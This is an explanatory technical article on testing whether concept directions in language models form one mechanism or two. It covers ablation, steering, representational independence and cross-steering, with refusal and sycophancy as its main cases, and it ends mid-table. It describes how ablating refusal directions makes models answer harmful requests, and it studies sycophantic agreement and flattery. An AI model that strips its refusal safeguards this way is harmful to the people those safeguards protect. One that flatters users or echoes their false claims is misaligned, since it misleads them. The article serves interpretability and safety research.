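# Causal independence tests between concept directions in neural networks

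## Concept directions and the question of one mechanism or two

Causal independence tests check whether two directions in a neural network's internal activity, both of which seem to represent the same behaviour, belong to one mechanism or two. A researcher removes, adds or swaps one direction and checks whether the other still has its usual effect. Most of these experiments use language models, and most concern either refusal, in which a chat model declines a request, or sycophancy, in which it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. The distinction matters in practice because, if two mechanisms produce refusal, a monitor that tracks only one will miss refusals produced by the other.

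### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, which mathematicians treat as a vector $x$ in a space of many dimensions. Gemma 2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, keeps 2,304 numbers per token and has 26 layers. Each layer computes an update from the current activations and adds it to them, so that after layer $\ell$ the activation is a running total:

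$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_\ell$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and $\Delta_k$ is what layer $k$ added. This running total is usually called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a communication channel. A layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it and "writes" to the stream by adding a vector. The stream has thousands of dimensions, so one layer can store information in a part of the space that some later layers read and others ignore. That information stays there unless another layer deletes it. A researcher can therefore find information in the stream that no later layer uses.

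### Concept directions

A concept direction is a vector in this space that someone proposes as the representation of a concept or behaviour. The idea rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that, under this hypothesis, adding or subtracting the direction should change the related behaviour, and the projection of an activation onto the direction should measure roughly how strongly the concept is present. It treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts that no single line captures. The expression of a direction is how strongly an activation points along it, measured by that projection or by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

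The commonest recipe for finding such a vector is the difference in means. Collect inputs $A$ that have the concept and inputs $B$ that lack it, average the activations of each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} x(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} x(b)$$

The recipe captures every average difference between the two sets. If every harmful request in $A$ is longer than the harmless ones in $B$, $r$ also reflects length.

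### Ablation and steering

Two interventions turn a direction from an observation into an experiment. Write $\hat r$ for $r$ scaled to length one. Ablation subtracts from the activation its projection on $\hat r$:

$$x' = x - (\hat r^{\top} x)\,\hat r$$

Afterwards $\hat r^{\top} x' = 0$, while everything perpendicular to $\hat r$ is as it was. Steering adds a multiple of the vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

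The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength and may be negative. Researchers usually steer at a single layer but ablate at every layer and token position, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back in.

Refusal is the historical example. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each model, they kept the direction that worked best on separate validation examples. Ablating it sharply reduced the models' refusal rates on 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Later work has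 disputed that there is only a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, reported several independent refusal directions, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, reported different directions for different kinds of refusal. Arditi and colleagues had also left open whether their direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

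### What the two interventions show about necessity and sufficiency

Ablation provides evidence about whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour. If the behaviour disappears when the direction is removed, it depended on that direction, at least on the inputs tested. Steering provides evidence about sufficiency, since a behaviour that appears when the direction is added shows that adding it is enough in that context. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) qualifies both conclusions in this way. The qualifications matter because another feature may compensate on other inputs, and either intervention can push activations into regions the network never reaches in ordinary use.

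Showing that adding a direction produces a behaviour doesn't establish that deleting it removes the behaviour, or vice versa. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified single-block network in which several components carry the same signal. If each carries enough to flip the output on its own, restoring any one of them flips it, but deleting any one leaves the output unchanged because the others remain, so each component is sufficient but not necessary. A direction can also be necessary but not sufficient, because adding it may do nothing in an unsuitable context. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that as long as steered text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely, so steering mostly promotes tokens that the context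 already partly supports.

Passing both tests is not enough to show that a direction is a mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their running example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that a successful intervention supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that this is *the* refusal mechanism. Other pathways might do the same job, and a steering vector may change the behaviour without being a variable that the network itself computes with.

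These experiments need controls because removing or adding almost anything might disturb a model enough to change its behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models that give up correct answers, includes as a control an ablation in a model whose candidate direction had failed an earlier screening. If behaviour had changed there too, the ablation would have been doing general damage.

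### Readable is not the same as used

A readout is a direction from which one can read a concept, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers usually find readouts first, because finding them takes only recorded activations. But readouts alone don't show what the network uses, a problem the field has known about for years. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties such as part of speech from the language model BERT and found that how well one could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on it.

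In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B questions about real entities and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A difference-in-means direction separated the two kinds of question with no ranking errors, but adding it to the activations made the model fabricate more. A second direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, separated the two kinds about equally well, and adding it cut fabrication from roughly 70% to 40%. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11, even though both detected the same distinction.

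In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) varied a direction continuously between a statistical discriminant and the plain mean difference, holding the side effect on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. A good detector gives less weight to dimensions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. This helps classification but does not show which dimensions the later layers are sensitive to. Shafran and Geva measured that sensitivity in four models and found it concentrated in a few dozen effective dimensions, around 1% of the residual stream, which change from one context to the next.

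### Four causal structures behind two directions

Suppose a researcher has two directions, $u$ and $v$, that both track refusal. At least four different arrangements inside the network would produce this.

*Two readouts of one mechanism.* A single internal signal leaves traces along both $u$ and $v$, and the behaviour depends on one trace only.

Two concept directions can form a chain, in which an early layer writes along $u$, a later layer reads $u$ and writes along $v$, and the behaviour depends on $v$. For example, a model might first represent that a request is harmful and then use that representation to compute whether to refuse. Both directions would matter, but as stages of one process.

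If there are two routes to one output, $u$ and $v$ carry separate signals that combine where the network's response is determined. One might represent "this is dangerous" and the other "this cannot be answered", and either one alone would be enough to produce a refusal.

Two concept directions can correlate in the data but belong to separate mechanisms, each driving its own behaviour. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a result of this kind for refusal and moral judgment in the open model OLMo-3. Ablating the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 0.25 to 0.00, while the moral judgment score barely differed (0.73 against 0.75). This is half of the evidence one would want, because it leaves open whether ablating a judgment direction would affect refusal.

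### A worked example

Take a network with a hidden signal $s$ that some layer writes equally along two perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$. The output is three times the component along $u$. For an input with $s = 2$:

$$x = 2u + 2v, \qquad y = 3\,(u^{\top}x) = 6$$

As $s$ varies from input to input, the components along $u$ and $v$ both equal $s$, and the output equals $3s$. Both directions predict the output perfectly, so further observation can't show which one the output depends on, but ablation can. At $s = 2$, removing $v$ leaves $x = 2u$ and the output stays at 6, while removing $u$ leaves $x = 2v$ and the output drops to 0. The network has one mechanism, and nothing downstream uses $v$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls such a direction causally disconnected, meaning that activations vary along it but the weights that follow map that variation to zero.

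Here, the difference-in-means recipe would return a vector pointing halfway between $u$ and $v$ instead of $u$ itself. If inputs with the concept have $s = 2$ and inputs without it have $s = 0$, the mean difference is $2u + 2v$. Ablating that vector takes the output from 6 to 0, and adding it to an input without the concept takes the output from 0 to 6. That vector passes as both necessary and sufficient, although its $v$ component contributes nothing to the output.

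The same arithmetic works for the other structures. Every output in the table starts at 6, and the last two columns give the result of ablating one direction and then adding 1 unit along the other.

| Structure | Toy network | Ablate $u$ | Ablate $v$ | Ablate $u$, add $v$ | Ablate $v$, add $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readouts | one signal puts 2 along each; output is 3 × $u$ component | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
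| Chain | 2 along $u$, which a later layer copies to $v$; output is 3 × $v$ component | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Two routes, one output | separate signals put 1 along each; output is 3 × their sum | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Separate outputs | separate signals put 2 along each; one output is 3 × $u$ component, the other 3 × $v$ component | 0 and 6 | 6 and 0 | 0 and 9 | 9 and 0 |

Evidence for a second mechanism thus has to show that the direction has an effect of its own and that this effect survives removal of the other direction. In the readout network, $v$ has no effect. In the chain, $u$ has a large effect, but it vanishes once $v$ is removed. A researcher who ran only the test in the fifth column on the chain would see $v$ working without $u$ and might report an independent mechanism, so each direction has to be tested with the other removed.

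Either finding can mislead. If the two-route network refuses whenever its output exceeds 2, ablating either $u$ or $v$ alone leaves an output of 3, so the model still refuses and neither direction appears to matter when judged by refusals. A small change to the readout network produces the opposite error. There is still one signal along $u$ and $v$, but the output is now twice the $u$ component plus the $v$ component, which again makes 6. Ablating $u$ now leaves 2, and adding 1 along $v$ raises that to 3. Both findings hold for $v$, yet the network still has one signal and one set of weights reading it, along a line between $u$ and $v$. The two findings are therefore only a minimum requirement for claiming two mechanisms. Distinguishing this network from one with two real routes requires inputs on which one signal is present without the other, and a network with a single signal has no such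 inputs.

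## Representational independence: does ablating one direction change the other?

The most direct test of two concept directions is to ablate one and check whether the activations still point along the other. For perpendicular directions, algebra seems to give the answer in advance. Let $u$ and $v$ have length one, with $u^{\top}v = 0$. Ablating $v$ leaves the component along $u$ as it was:

$$u^{\top}\big(x - (v^{\top}x)\,v\big) = u^{\top}x - (v^{\top}x)(u^{\top}v) = u^{\top}x$$

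Ablating $u$ is guaranteed to leave the component along a perpendicular direction $v$ unchanged only within a single activation. Every later layer computes its update from the altered activation, and may then write a different amount along $v$. Suppose a token's activation is $x = 2u$ when it enters a layer, and the layer copies the positive part of the $u$ component onto $v$ by adding $\max(0, u^{\top}x)\,v$. Normally the result is $2u + 2v$. If a researcher ablates $u$ before this layer, there is nothing to copy, and the $v$ component of the result drops from 2 to 0. Ablating $v$ instead leaves the $u$ component at 2, so researchers have to ablate each direction in turn and measure the effect on the other.

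### What a right angle shows

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. This is one reason for caution about a practice that Wollschläger and colleagues say is common, treating a right angle between two directions as a sign of causal independence. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) puts the standard deviation of the cosine between unrelated vectors at about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. The figure is about 0.021 for Gemma 2-2B, whose activations have fewer dimensions.

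Perpendicular directions can also carry related information. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this with vectors drawn uniformly from a unit sphere. The squares of a vector's components add up to one, so a large component along one axis forces small ones along all the others. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared the angles between directions for seven behaviours with the effect of steering one behaviour on another, and found that the angles predicted the effects only modestly.

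Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave a more basic reason to distrust angles. Their argument concerns the last step of the computation, where the model compares its final activation $\lambda$ with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ in its vocabulary. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda^{\top}\gamma(y))$. Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace every $\gamma(y)$ by $A\gamma(y)$, and replace $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$. The matrices cancel:

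$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^{\top}(A\gamma(y)) = \lambda^{\top}A^{-1}A\,\gamma(y) = \lambda^{\top}\gamma(y)$$

Every probability stays the same, and the training objective depends only on those probabilities, so both versions have the same loss. But the angles between concept vectors can change. Suppose the difference between male and female words is $(1, 0)$ and the difference between English and French words is $(0, 1)$. A matrix that sends $(a, b)$ to $(a+b, b)$ leaves the gender vector unchanged and moves the language vector to $(1, 1)$. The angle between the same two concepts can therefore be 90° in one model and 45° in another, even though the models have identical outputs.

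Park and colleagues proposed a different way of measuring angles. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is a rule for computing angles under which all such pairs come out perpendicular. To find one, they assumed that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they arrived at

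$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma'$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The inverse gives less weight to directions along which word vectors vary a lot. In Llama 2 7B, most of the 27 concepts they examined were nearly perpendicular under this rule unless their meanings were related. An intervention built from it raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without affecting the choice between "king" and "King". Ordinary angles worked fairly well in Llama 2 too, but not in the first-generation Gemma 2B.

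*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* may explain why ordinary angles partly work. It reports that gradient descent tends to settle on solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular, even though the training objective doesn't require it. So a right angle might carry some information, but how much depends on the model.

The causal inner product can also mislead, because it can make directions nearly perpendicular regardless of what they represent. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same rescaling to words for joy and sadness, to nonsense categories that grouped items such as "toaster" and "penguin", and to random word vectors that came from no trained model. All came out nearly perpendicular, even joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026),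 in *When Language Representations Interact*, acknowledged this problem in a study of 28 language pairs and looked instead at the pairs that were not perpendicular. Those pairs followed known similarities between languages, so they described languages as "largely separable but not independent".

Park and colleagues didn't extend their method to the intermediate layers, where most refusal experiments take place. In those layers, neither kind of angle can replace an intervention. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) accept this in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* for two refusal directions about 75° apart, and base their argument on ablation and steering.

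### Perpendicular refusal directions that affect each other

Wollschläger and colleagues used chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families to test whether ablating one direction changes another. They found refusal directions by starting from a random vector and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce an error (gradient descent), rather than by averaging activations. The error was small when ablating the vector led the model to answer harmful requests, adding it led the model to refuse harmless ones, and ablating it left answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

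They then extended the search from single vectors to whole regions. A concept cone is the set of all non-negative combinations of some perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$:

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n : \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \text{ excluding the zero vector}$$

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal. They tested 256 directions from each cone and reported refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in a cone lost much of their effect, and this happened faster in smaller models.

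A cone of refusal directions doesn't show that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends only on the activation's component along a unit vector $w$, and choose four mutually perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with $w$. Adding any non-negative combination of them increases that component, so the cone contains infinitely many directions that induce refusal through one mechanism. But if the activation points along $w$, ablating one of the four vectors removes only a quarter of the component. Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions from high-dimensional cones still induced refusal well even when ablating them had become less effective. Dependence on a single direction could explain this, but so could other things.

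This left open whether the perpendicular axes of a cone act separately. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction $u$ constrained to be exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction $v$. They ran a model on 128 harmful instructions and, at every layer, recorded the cosine between the last token's activation and each direction. Then they repeated the run with one direction ablated.

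Ablating $u$ reduced the expression of $v$ in the later layers, and ablating $v$ reduced the expression of $u$. Other models showed such interactions on a separate set of harmful prompts. Because the effect is mutual, it rules out a simple chain, in which ablating the later stage leaves the earlier one intact. It fits a network whose later layers read both directions and write to both. For example, suppose a layer receives $x = u + v$ and adds the sum of the two components, here 2, along each direction. The result is $3u + 3v$. Ablating $u$ throughout lowers the sum to 1, so the $v$ component ends at 2 instead of 3. Ablating $v$ reduces the $u$ component by the same amount.

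### The definition of representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues responded with a stricter criterion. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, for every layer $\ell$ in a chosen set $L$,

$$\cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, u\big) = \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{\setminus v}, u\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{\setminus u}, v\big)$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ in an ordinary run, and $x^{(\ell)}_{\setminus v}$ is the activation at that layer when the researcher ablates $v$ throughout. The cosine is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it lies between −1 and 1. The left-hand equation requires that ablating $v$ leave the expression of $u$ unchanged, and the right-hand equation requires the reverse.

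The activations under ablation build on each other from layer to layer:

$$x^{(\ell)}_{\setminus v} = P_v\Big(x^{(\ell-1)}_{\setminus v} + f^{(\ell)}\big(x^{(\ell-1)}_{\setminus v}\big)\Big)$$

The function $f^{(\ell)}$ is the update that layer $\ell$ computes, and $P_v$ ablates $v$. Each layer therefore receives an activation without $v$, and if its update writes $v$ back in, $P_v removes it again. This lets the criterion detect the copying layer from the start of the section. That layer copies $u$ onto $v$ inside $f^{(\ell)}$, and the missing $v$ component appears in the cosine at the next layer.

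The criterion also nearly requires the directions to be perpendicular. If $u^{\top}v$ is not zero, ablating $v$ changes the component along $u$ by $(u^{\top}v)(v^{\top}x)$ before any later layer acts. The definition applies only to particular inputs and layers, so two directions that pass the test on harmful instructions could fail it on poems or tax questions.

### The penalty and what it rewards

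Exact equality almost never holds for two directions picked in advance, so Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that come close. They added a penalty to the training error for the new direction $u$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepInd}} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\Big[\big(\cos(x^{(\ell)}, u) - \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{\setminus v}, u)\big)^2 + \big(\cos(x^{(\ell)}, v) - \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{\setminus u}, v)\big)^2\Big]$$

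The penalty sums the squared changes in the two cosines at each layer, then averages over the $|L|$ layers. It is zero only if both equations of the definition hold at every layer in $L$. The paper's main text describes the penalty at the last token, while its appendix describes an average over all tokens of the harmful instructions. $L$ covers the first 90% of the layers because enforcing the criterion close to the output restricted the output too much. This leaves the last two or three layers of Gemma 2-2B unconstrained, and two separate signals could still interact there.

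The penalty had a weight of 200, compared with 1 for the requirement that ablation remove refusal. Even with this weight, squaring the change in cosine makes the penalty small for directions that have little cosine with the activations to begin with. Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the activations and loses a third of it at every layer when $v$ is ablated. The change is 0.1, its square is 0.01, and the weighted penalty is 2. If a direction with a cosine of 0.02 disappears completely, the weighted penalty is only $200 \times 0.0004 = 0.08$. Training can therefore lower the penalty by choosing directions that have small cosines with the activations, even if those directions depend entirely on $v$. Measuring the relative change in expression would reveal such cases. The refusal requirement gives some protection against the extreme case, because ablating a direction with no component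 in the activations would not affect refusal.

### The directions that training found

With the penalty in place, Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 2-2B that controlled refusal, yet ablating either this direction or the difference-in-means direction barely changed the expression of the other. They then searched for more directions, requiring each to be representationally independent of the difference-in-means direction and of every direction found so far, so the penalty became a sum over all of them. Because results varied a lot between training runs, they trained five candidates for each place in the sequence and kept the one that worked best on validation prompts. They repeated this five times.

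All the directions affected refusal more than random vectors did, but the effect declined along the sequence. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that each new constraint may make the search harder, or that a model may contain only a few directions that contribute independently to refusal. The decline alone can't show which explanation is right, so the number of directions found can't be taken as the number of independent directions in the model.

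Wollschläger and colleagues also ablated several of the directions together in Gemma 2-2B. Each added direction increased the effect on refusal. With four or more, the effect exceeded that of ablating the difference-in-means direction, but further gains were small. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers worked no better than ablating one. They concluded that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal and that several mechanisms drive it.

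### From independent expression to independent mechanisms

There is good evidence that these directions exist and that a model's refusals can respond to a direction that barely interacts with the difference-in-means direction. The evidence that the directions act through separate mechanisms is much weaker.

Wollschläger and colleagues trained the directions to pass the independence criterion. The space is so large that it contains many candidates that could appear independent. The trained directions can still pass on fresh prompts, which would show that the property generalises to new prompts, but not that two directions found for other reasons would also pass.

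Wollschläger and colleagues also generated their training targets with a single direction, the difference-in-means direction. They ablated it to produce example answers to harmful requests, and added it on harmless requests to produce example refusals. They then trained every later direction to push the model towards those same outputs. Two different directions can do this by acting on the same downstream computation. They list the shared targets as a limitation and suggest using more varied ones, which might uncover further mechanisms.

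It is also unclear what the new directions represent. The difference-in-means direction $v$ is the gap between two averages, so harmful and harmless prompts have the same average projection onto any direction exactly perpendicular to $v$, at the layer and token where the researchers computed it. A perpendicular refusal direction therefore can't be a second signal of harmfulness there in the ordinary sense. It might separate one kind of harmful request from another, separate harmful from harmless prompts at a different layer, or be a component that the refusal computation needs and that is present in nearly every prompt. The criterion doesn't distinguish between these possibilities because it doesn't measure what a direction encodes.

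Representational independence also doesn't measure how a direction affects behaviour. Suppose separate signals in a network set the components along $u$ and $v$ to 2 each, and the output is their product, 4. Ablating either direction leaves the other component at 2, so the two are representationally independent, yet neither affects the output once the other is ablated. *Parasite Features* (2026) uses a definition of independence that would detect this dependence. Under that definition, moving along a direction that distinguishes inputs must not change the decision boundary set by a direction that steers outputs. For refusal, the corresponding test would be whether steering along $u$ still changes the refusal rate by the same amount after ablating $v$.

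Of the toy networks in the previous section, the chain fails this criterion because ablating the early stage removes the late one. The two-readout network passes when we compare components, because a signal from elsewhere writes along both directions and ablating either leaves the other at 2. The network with two real routes passes for the same reason. Representational independence is therefore good evidence against a chain between the directions, but it can't distinguish one signal that writes along both directions from two separate signals.

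The growing joint effect doesn't settle this either. If one signal is spread equally over five perpendicular directions and the output is the sum of the five components, ablating one direction leaves 80% of the output, ablating two leaves 60%, and so on down to zero. The joint effect grows at every step even though there is only one signal and one computation reading it. This example doesn't match Gemma, because the difference-in-means direction would contain the whole signal, and ablating a set of directions could not have a larger effect than ablating that one. The example does match if requests about weapons and requests about fraud push the activations in somewhat different directions. The difference-in-means direction then captures what they have in common and misses the rest, so ablating more directions removes more of one multi-dimensional representation and can have a larger effect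 than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone.

The joint effect of ablating several directions can also grow when the directions weren't selected for independence. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) reports ablations of directions from a singular value decomposition, which ranks perpendicular directions by how much variation they account for. In a Qwen model, the refusal rate was 0.92 with one direction ablated, 0.54 with three and 0.24 with five. In a Llama model, it was 0.80 with three and 0.92 with five, so ablating more directions had less effect over this range. The paper interprets the Llama pattern as the kind of redundancy a concept cone would produce, but says that the data don't exclude other explanations. A growing joint effect also doesn't establish additivity, which would require the joint effect to equal the sum of the separate effects.

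The several difference-in-means directions may have brought no gain because they overlap heavily, so removing a second one takes away little beyond what the first already did. A better comparison would be a set of perpendicular refusal directions trained without the penalty. If their joint effect grew just as fast, representational independence would have contributed nothing to it.

### Errors from the cosine

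Cosine can also indicate a dependence that does not exist, because it depends on the length of the whole activation as well as on the component of interest. For example, $x = (3, 4)$ has length 5, so its cosine with the second axis is $4/5 = 0.8$. Ablating the first axis gives $(0, 4)$, whose cosine with the second axis is 1.0. Under the cosine criterion, this change counts as dependence, even though the component along the second axis is still 4. This false dependence arises even with perpendicular directions in a single activation, before any layer mixes them.

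The error grows with the share of the activation that lies along the ablated direction. If $c$ is the cosine between the activation and the ablated direction, ablation multiplies the activation's cosine with any perpendicular direction by $1/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. In the example, $c = 0.6$ and the factor is 1.25. Real activations have thousands of other components. If the example activation also had a component of norm 12 perpendicular to both axes, its length would be 13, and ablation would raise its cosine with the second axis from $4/13 = 0.308$ to $4/\sqrt{160} = 0.316$, a change few researchers would notice on a plot.

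Shortening the activation in this way can only move a cosine further from zero, so it can't explain why ablating one refusal direction reduced the expression of the other in the experiment with 128 instructions. If anything, it made the reduction look smaller.

The same arithmetic can hide a dependence. In the network whose later layer reads both directions and writes to both, ablating $u$ lowered the $v$ component from 3 to 2. If the activation also has an unrelated component of norm 2.68, its cosine with $v$ is 0.60 both before and after the ablation, because the activation's norm shrinks in the same proportion as its $v$ component. The directions therefore pass both halves of the criterion, the second by symmetry, although ablating either one reduces the other's component by a third. The projection $v^{\top}x$ shows this loss directly because it isn't divided by the activation's norm.

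## Cross-steering: does each direction change only its own behaviour?

Two directions can be representationally independent and still depend on each other in how they affect behaviour. Cross-steering measures the behaviour itself. A researcher adds each direction to the activations in turn and records how often the model shows each behaviour under study. The results fill a table with a row for each steered direction and a column for each measured behaviour:

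| Steered direction | Change in behaviour A | Change in behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | intended effect | cross-effect |
| $b$ | cross-effect | intended effect |

If A and B have separate mechanisms and each direction acts only on its own, the cross-effects are zero. If both directions act on one shared mechanism, each changes both behaviours, so all four cells change.

If the first row shows that steering along $a$ changes A but not B, B may simply be harder to change by any means, and only the second row can rule that out. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, take this reasoning from cognitive science. The best evidence in that field that two mental processes are distinct is a double dissociation, in which either process can be impaired while the other stays intact.

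### A table for 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) filled in such a table for 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. They included a row only for each direction that reliably changed its own behaviour, which left 47 to 52 rows per model. The prompts came from six sets, including coding tasks, angry customers and borderline-harmful requests, because a cross-effect can show up only where the affected behaviour could occur. Another model scored every response on every behaviour, mostly on a 1-to-4 scale.

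Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant cross-effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007. The effect also depended on which direction in a pair was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two directions can't predict these opposite effects because it is the same in either order.

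A cross-effect doesn't prove a shared mechanism, however. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the table, and it was mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. A direction that makes answers more elaborate will add both examples and explanations, so the two can look dependent even when separate mechanisms produce them. This pattern doesn't explain every cross-effect, since roughly half of the significant ones stayed much the same after Ong and colleagues removed it.

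### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports the main cross-steering experiment on sycophancy, which compared three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it gives the user exaggerated flattery, whether or not the claim is true.

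They built nine datasets of 3,904 to 8,000 rows each, one of simple arithmetic and eight of factual statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. In each dataset, they separately varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response contained praise. To make the praise unambiguously excessive, they had users introduce themselves with credentials that made it unnecessary. For example, a response might tell a mathematics professor at Caltech that a question about 18 − 12 is insightful.

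A model that repeats a false claim may be deferring to the user or may not know the claim is false. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user expressed no view. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable answer, even when they paraphrased the question, and the model had to give it in at least 40 of 50 samples. They also excluded questions on which the model's overall uncertainty was too high.

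They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at every layer, from the activation at the end of the response. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 35. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2. Vennemeyer and colleagues concluded that the model starts with a general signal of agreement and later separates sycophantic from genuine agreement.

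Steering produced similar results. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction made the model accept more false claims, while genuine agreement and praise hardly changed. Subtracting the genuine-agreement direction made it accept fewer true claims and also had little effect on the other two behaviours. Adding the praise direction increased praise. The effects began around layer 20, about where the two agreement directions separate.

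### The selectivity ratio

Vennemeyer and colleagues summarised each row of the table with a selectivity ratio. At layer $\ell$ it is

$$s_\ell = \frac{|\Delta\text{Primary}_\ell|}{\max(\epsilon, |\Delta\text{Cross}_\ell|)}$$

$\Delta\text{Primary}_\ell$ is the change in the intended behaviour, $\Delta\text{Cross}_\ell$ is the largest change in any other behaviour, and $\epsilon$ is a minimum of one percentage point that stops the ratio from exploding when the cross-effect is close to zero. Averaged over layers, the ratios were:

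| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

All nine ratios are well above 1, but their exact size means little because a few layers can raise the average. Suppose steering at one layer has an intended effect of 40 points and a cross-effect of 1, and steering at another layer has 10 points of each. The ratios are 40 and 1, with a mean of 20.5, although the total intended effect is less than five times the total cross-effect. The praise ratios also compare changes on two different scales. According to the paper's appendix, the praise score is an average sentiment between −1 and 1, which a classifier assigned to one-word descriptions of the user.

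A high ratio can also come from a weak intervention. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark that divides the effect of steering on its target by its effect on other behaviours, gives one method a ratio above 7 for reducing bias in two models, although the method hardly reduced bias. Cross-effects also depend on how researchers build the vector, as well as on the behaviours themselves. In the same benchmark, two methods for reducing one kind of hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B had opposite effects on another kind.

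The selective fraction is the share of layers, or of other experimental settings, at which steering is selective. A few extreme layers can't dominate it as they can an average, but it depends on what counts as selective. If any improvement in the intended behaviour is enough, noise alone will produce some selective settings.

### Floor and ceiling effects

The knowledge filter leaves only questions whose answers the model knows, so without steering the model accepts all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Half of the claims are true, so genuine agreement starts at its maximum of about 50% of responses, and sycophantic agreement starts near zero. Vennemeyer and colleagues give this as their reason for steering sycophantic agreement only upwards and genuine agreement only downwards.

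With these starting points, a single agreement axis would give the same two results:

| Push along one shared agreement axis | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
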